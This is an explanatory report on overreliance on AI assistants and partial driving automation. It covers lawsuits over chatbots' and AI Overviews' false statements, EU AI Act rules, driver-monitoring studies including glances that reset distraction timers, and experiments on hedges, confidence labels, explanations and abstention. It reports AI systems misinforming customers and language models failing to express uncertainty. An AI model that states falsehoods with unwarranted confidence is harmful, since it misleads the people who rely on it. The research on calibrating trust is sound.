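The clearest ruling against a company involved a small loss. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares after his grandmother died in 2022. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling. The airline argued that the correct information was on another page of its site, and that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of an airline's website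 against another.

People in America who sued over false AI statements about themselves have had less success. ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and Walters hadn't suffered any loss. Microsoft's search engine confused an aerospace educator with a convicted criminal, and another judge sent the resulting suit to private arbitration. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol. None of these outcomes establishes what an AI company owes someone whose customers left because they believed a false AI answer.

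On 28 May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had made about publishers. One summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they combine and rewrite material instead of just pointing to it. It also rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the results (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The order is preliminary, and Google has announced an appeal, according to Security Management.

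The two courts disagree about what a disclaimer does. In Walters's case, the reader had doubted the answer, so the warning matched what happened. The Munich court has the better argument about search summaries, because most readers won't check them, and Google can correct a false summary once for everyone, while each reader would have to discover the error separately. But liability for every false statement would lead companies to make their systems decline more questions, including many that they would have answered correctly.

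Section 230, a US federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but no court has settled whether it covers text that a company's own AI generates. DeVerna and colleagues want Congress to remove that protection for harmful AI health information and to extend malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance.

When lawyers file invented citations, their opponents and the courts bear much of the cost. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. The other side may have spent far more than $1,000 searching for cases that didn't exist. When an English police officer had Copilot write a victim's statement designed to "make a judge or reader weep", the defendant bore the risk. Bot Mutiny reports that the Court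 of Appeal condemned the practice but left the defendant's four-year sentence in place.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Companies must design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency. High-risk uses include helping judges research the law and helping officials decide who gets public benefits. An ordinary chatbot that answers a patient's question usually falls outside the category, so the rule mostly protects people who deal with a trained professional rather than directly with the AI.

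These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act's disclosure rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, though AI generators already on the market got extra time to add technical markings. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Readers can learn from these disclosures that a text came from AI, but not how likely it is to be wrong.

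### The case for and against fast release

People who favour fast release can point to large benefits that delay would withhold. DeVerna and colleagues, who criticise the current system, accept that chatbots explain medical jargon in plain language at any hour and may be the only advice some people can afford. Real use also exposes errors that testing misses, as the question about rocks did, and a company can correct its system for every user at once.

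The weakness of this argument is that companies mostly correct the errors that somebody notices. A recommendation to put glue on pizza is so absurd that it spreads quickly and hardly anyone will follow it. A liver test range that is wrong for a particular patient looks like any other medical fact, so it can stay up until an expert happens to check it. Companies that rely on complaints therefore tend to remove the least dangerous errors first. Users don't reliably learn from experience either. In experiments, people adapted to a bad assistant when they found out the right answers, but hardly at all when they didn't.

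Suppose that out of every 100 people with a health question, ordinary search helps 80 and seriously misleads one, while an AI summary helps 90 and seriously misleads two. If helping someone is worth 10 dollars on average, the summary adds 100 dollars of benefit per 100 people but misleads one more person. Releasing it is worthwhile only if misleading someone does less than 100 dollars of harm on average. That seems likely for questions about mild colds and very unlikely for chest pain, so it may be best to release summaries for some questions and not others. If the summary misled no more people than search did, releasing it would be worthwhile for both kinds of question.

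To get the real numbers, researchers would need a random sample of the questions people ask and independent experts to grade both the summaries and the ordinary search results. Outsiders can already do part of this. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), for example, examines how often the summaries appear and how faithfully their claims follow the sources, although a claim that matches its source can still mislead a patient who reads it.

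The harm is harder to measure. Companies could withhold health summaries from a randomly chosen group of consenting users and compare how soon people in each group sought care for serious symptoms. Google already tests changes on a share of its traffic, and ChatGPT Health can connect to medical records, so the companies are well placed to run this trial. Researchers could test whether the companies correct errors quickly by rewording the question behind each reported error in 20 ways and asking all 20 versions a month later. If most of the answers were still wrong, the case for releasing first and fixing later would be much weaker.

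## What brings trust closer to reliability?

Alarms, confidence labels and explanations more readily change people's trust in a machine than help them catch its mistakes. Designs that do help people catch mistakes usually take more effort to use, and people tend to like them less. Publishing a system's safety record could correct people's beliefs about its average performance, but experiments have had mixed results on how much people would take the record into account.

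A remedy can make people more cautious without making them better at telling when an AI is right. Suppose people accept 90% of an assistant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. A warning that lowers both figures by 15 points leaves the gap unchanged, while one that lowers only the second figure by 15 points widens it to 45. For drivers who supervise a car, a remedy works if they are ready to act when the car makes a mistake.

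### Monitoring the driver

Some cars check on drivers by sensing force or touch on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes or head. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe what a 2020 Tesla Model 3 did when its wheel sensor detected nothing. A grey icon, a flashing blue light and a written message prompted the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally the tone became continuous, the car slowed, and the driver lost access to Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

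The 14 drivers in this study each had an hour and a half of training. They learned to nudge the wheel on cue. Between their first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%, IIHS reports. Around the alerts, though, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. Only 72 alerts escalated because a driver was too slow, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, which disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the penalty doesn't deter everyone. Because the alarms were very good at getting people to nudge the wheel, an alarm tied to a better measure of attention might teach a better habit.

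Drivers find it harder to look away from the road undetected when a camera monitors them, but the camera can still miss distraction. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 involving Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system with a driver-facing camera. Both Fords hit stationary cars at more than 70 miles per hour, and neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered first. The crashes killed three people. In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's infotainment system, and each brief glance back at the road restarted the timer for the distraction alert. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired, speeding and probably using her phone. The camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

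A timer that restarts whenever the driver glances at the road allows a lot of distraction. Suppose the alert sounds after five seconds of looking away. A driver who repeatedly looks at a screen for 4.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second will never hear it, despite looking away 90% of the time. At 70 miles per hour, the car travels about 140 metres during each look at the screen. Pnina Gershon of MIT calls such brief glances at the road "check behaviors" in the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026).

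The NTSB wants monitors to evaluate a driver's glances over a longer period, which would catch this driver. But a camera only shows where someone is looking, so a better monitor would not help drivers like those on the Swedish test track who looked straight at an object and hit it.

### Rating the safeguards

IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial driving automation in March 2024. It rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). To earn a "good" rating, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, and stop the car if the driver ignores the warnings. It must also let the driver steer without resistance and must not work while automatic emergency braking is off.

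These ratings assess design, so a high mark doesn't prove that a safeguard prevents crashes. On the IIHS scorecard, the highest mark for driver monitoring was "acceptable", which only Ford's two systems, including BlueCruise, received. The scorecard also rated BlueCruise poor overall and poor for safety features, and those marks were a better guide to its problems. Two years later, NTSB (2026) criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set the cruise control up to 20 miles per hour above the speed limit. Emergency braking probably couldn't have handled either crash, but the Philadelphia driver was going 27 miles per hour over the limit.

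Partial automation that shares the steering with drivers may keep them more involved. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose systems allowed some manual steering were more inclined to take an active role. People choose their own cars, so the kind of driver each brand attracts may explain some of this difference.

### Training, names and removing the supervisor

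Training alone has not done much. In the Swedish track study, a class worked little better than a manual, and the Tesla drivers became less attentive despite their training. Neither study had an untrained group, so training may still have helped a little.

Names affect what people expect at first, and California, China and Britain now restrict them. People who knew only the names of driver-assistance systems were much more likely to think "Autopilot" was safe to use with hands off the wheel than the others. But experience with a system can outweigh its name. In a later IIHS survey, covered in Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022), 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of people who used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands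 off the wheel, which may persuade them more than any name. It also monitors them with a camera, so monitoring evidently doesn't stop people from overestimating a system.

The surest remedy for inattentive supervision is a car that needs no supervision, because its passengers can sleep without adding to the danger. This works only where the car can do all the driving safely. Waymo has shown that its cars can do so in five cities, as measured by injury crashes, but nobody has shown this for an ordinary family car that must go everywhere.

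### Saying how sure the assistant is

An assistant that admits doubt can reduce over-reliance. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. For some, the AI expressed no doubt. For others, half of its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", or an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems". Discrimination can be calculated from the researchers' estimates of how often people answered correctly.

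| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

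People got 63.9% of the questions right with no hedges and 72.8% right with first-person hedges. They got 67.9% right with impersonal hedges, but that improvement could be due to chance. The breakdown in the table is exploratory, so its smaller differences may also be due to chance.

The researchers placed these hedges at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People seem to have done better because the hedges made them more careful. In the first-person group, they reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should work better still. But people who never saw the AI did best, with 74.2% right, because nearly all of them searched for themselves. An AI that is wrong half the time is a poor aid even when it expresses doubt, and people would have much more reason to accept an ordinary assistant's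 answers.

Confidence labels did less to bring trust closer to reliability in a larger trial. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong version of the drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage or source icons, and others had none of these.

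On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. Among people who saw a confidence signal, answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62. The signal therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The researchers had assigned it without regard to which answers were right, and it had a similar effect on right and wrong ones. A label like this can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the developer makes it match the model's actual errors. Mislabeling an answer would distort people's judgment of it about as much as labeling it correctly would improve it.

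People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, some participants took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it showed how much of the answer was accurate or how closely the answer matched its source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". For that person, even an accurate figure could discourage checking.

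Showing a range instead of a single figure doesn't consistently bring trust closer to reliability. *Missing Pieces* (2024) tested several ways of presenting uncertain earnings estimates to gig drivers on the job, and found that the effects on trust and reliance varied. Drivers' trust in the tool at the end of the study depended partly on how accurate its estimate had seemed on the first day.

### Explanations and warnings about limits

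Explanations usually don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the explanation for a wrong answer usually doesn't look any worse. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that explanations can increase reliance without helping people and AI perform better together.

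Explanations can sometimes help people discriminate between right and wrong advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations helped people accept right advice but not reject wrong advice. If people go from accepting 70% of right advice to 80%, and keep accepting 50% of wrong advice, discrimination (the gap between the two rates) rises from 20 to 30 percentage points. Such explanations suit people who ignore good advice, but they wouldn't help someone who already accepts all advice.

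Telling people about a model's weaknesses has not helped much so far. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their skin-lesion study, in which each participant judged 15 AI assessments. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. The last group also saw how slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. This demonstration had small, inconsistent effects on people's ratings of individual predictions, and no effect that held up on a general trust questionnaire. It made no difference whether the example predictions were confident or unconfident.

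People's trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people need feedback to adapt to a bad assistant, since participants never found out which lesions were cancerous. The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the AI's performance, while the introduction they got explained about 3%. The study compared average trust with average performance, so it can't show whether the warning helped anyone reject the wrong predictions.

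### Thinking first, checking sources and declining

Designs that make people think before accepting an AI's answer can reduce over-reliance more than explanations alone. Buçinca and colleagues found this in 2021 when they compared several such "cognitive forcing" designs, including one that made people decide before seeing the AI's answer and one that made them wait for it. The designs helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't, so the users who most need help may benefit least.

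Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's can help a person choose what to check. Suppose a person gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, an AI gets 90% right, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 questions, they would disagree on 34, including 7 of the 10 the AI gets wrong. The person could therefore catch most of the AI's errors by looking up only those 34, about a third of the questions. They would not know which 34 to check if they had read the AI's answers first. The benefit shrinks if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, or if the person is only guessing.

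Source links help only if people read the sources, and many don't. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked at least one link for roughly a third of the AI's answers, but said they had relied on the linked sources for about two thirds. Some may have read only the titles; one participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. Warren and colleagues describe another experiment in which checking the sources made people better at deciding when to rely on the AI, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* warns that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support a claim.

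Putting the relevant passage next to the claim would make checking quicker. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, people preferred such excerpts to bare links, and an earlier study cited in that paper found that people engaged more with evidence they could open within the page. If a check took ten seconds instead of two minutes, it would be worth making on many more questions. An excerpt could still mislead if the AI chose it badly or left out a following sentence that changed its meaning.

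A model that declines to answer when it is unsure removes some errors before the user sees them. On the hard questions in Artificial Analysis's test, a user who believed every answer from Claude Fable 5.2 would be right 87% of the time, compared with 96% for Gemini 4 Argon, which declines far more often. Users get this protection without effort or skill, but they also get 31 fewer right answers per 100 questions. If they take those 31 questions to a less careful assistant, they may lose much of the benefit.

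### Why companies may not adopt what works

People often dislike the designs that help them most. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the designs that reduced over-reliance most got the worst ratings. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 points but lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges didn't lower willingness, but their benefit was smaller and uncertain. Mueller and colleagues report that attention reminders only mildly annoy regular users of driver assistance, who dislike lockouts much more.

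Users immediately notice a delay, a hedge or an alarm, but they may never notice an error that one of them prevented. A company that adds these features can therefore lose customers to a competitor whose product is more pleasant to use but leads them into more errors. This may help explain why language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, as *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found, and why news chatbots had almost stopped declining questions by 2025. The papers don't show that competition was the cause.

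Drivers can accept monitoring. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* reports high acceptance of a camera that monitors drivers, which surprised the institute's president. But *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* suggests that the drivers who get the most alerts would probably benefit most, and examines ways to make the system more acceptable to them. Those drivers could find the system annoying even if average approval is high.

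Overconfidence can also make a company lose trust when its users learn the truth. In the trial by Warren and colleagues, people's trust in a chatbot fell by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale when they learned that its answer was wrong, and the drop was larger when the answer had come with a high-confidence signal. This gives companies a reason to be honest about doubt, but only where users discover errors. Where users don't, a common standard would work better, because every company would have to accept the same inconvenience. Employers can also insist on designs that their staff dislike, since they bear more of the consequences of mistakes.

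### Does publishing the record change minds?

A published error rate can help people distinguish safe products from dangerous ones, though it can't show which of an assistant's answers is wrong. US rules require driverless taxi operators to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS says the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Requiring every operator to publish its driverless mileage by city would improve the system at little expense.

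A reporting rule for driver assistance also depends on companies learning about crashes. The NTSB found that Ford's data link didn't transmit direct evidence of a crash, such as an airbag opening, and that manufacturers differed in where they got their information. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 90 and the other of 30. Their reports would make the better-informed company look three times as dangerous. The NTSB therefore wants the government to require cars to record data about automation and to notify someone automatically after a crash.

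Even accurate figures may not change many minds. Ventura and colleagues told their participants how accurate the skin-lesion AI was overall, but people's ratings didn't simply follow that figure. In other experiments they review, the accuracy people saw for themselves often mattered more than the accuracy researchers stated. Passengers can't observe a driverless taxi's injury rate for themselves, so a published rate might matter more for cars than stated accuracy did in these experiments.

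Disclosure can also backfire, as it often did when Dietvorst and colleagues showed people an algorithm's full results. Polls don't show whether this would happen with self-driving cars, because many of the Americans who distrust them have probably never seen Waymo's record. To test this, pollsters could show Waymo's injury rate and the human benchmark to a random half of their sample, ask everyone whether a Waymo or a human-driven car is safer, and ask again a month later.

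AI companies could publish error rates too, preferably as shares of all answers, which are harder to misread than the "hallucination rate". In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that qualified experts should test and certify what AI systems produce, instead of relying on explanations to win users' trust. Such tests would be most useful if they reported errors by topic, so that users knew which answers to check.
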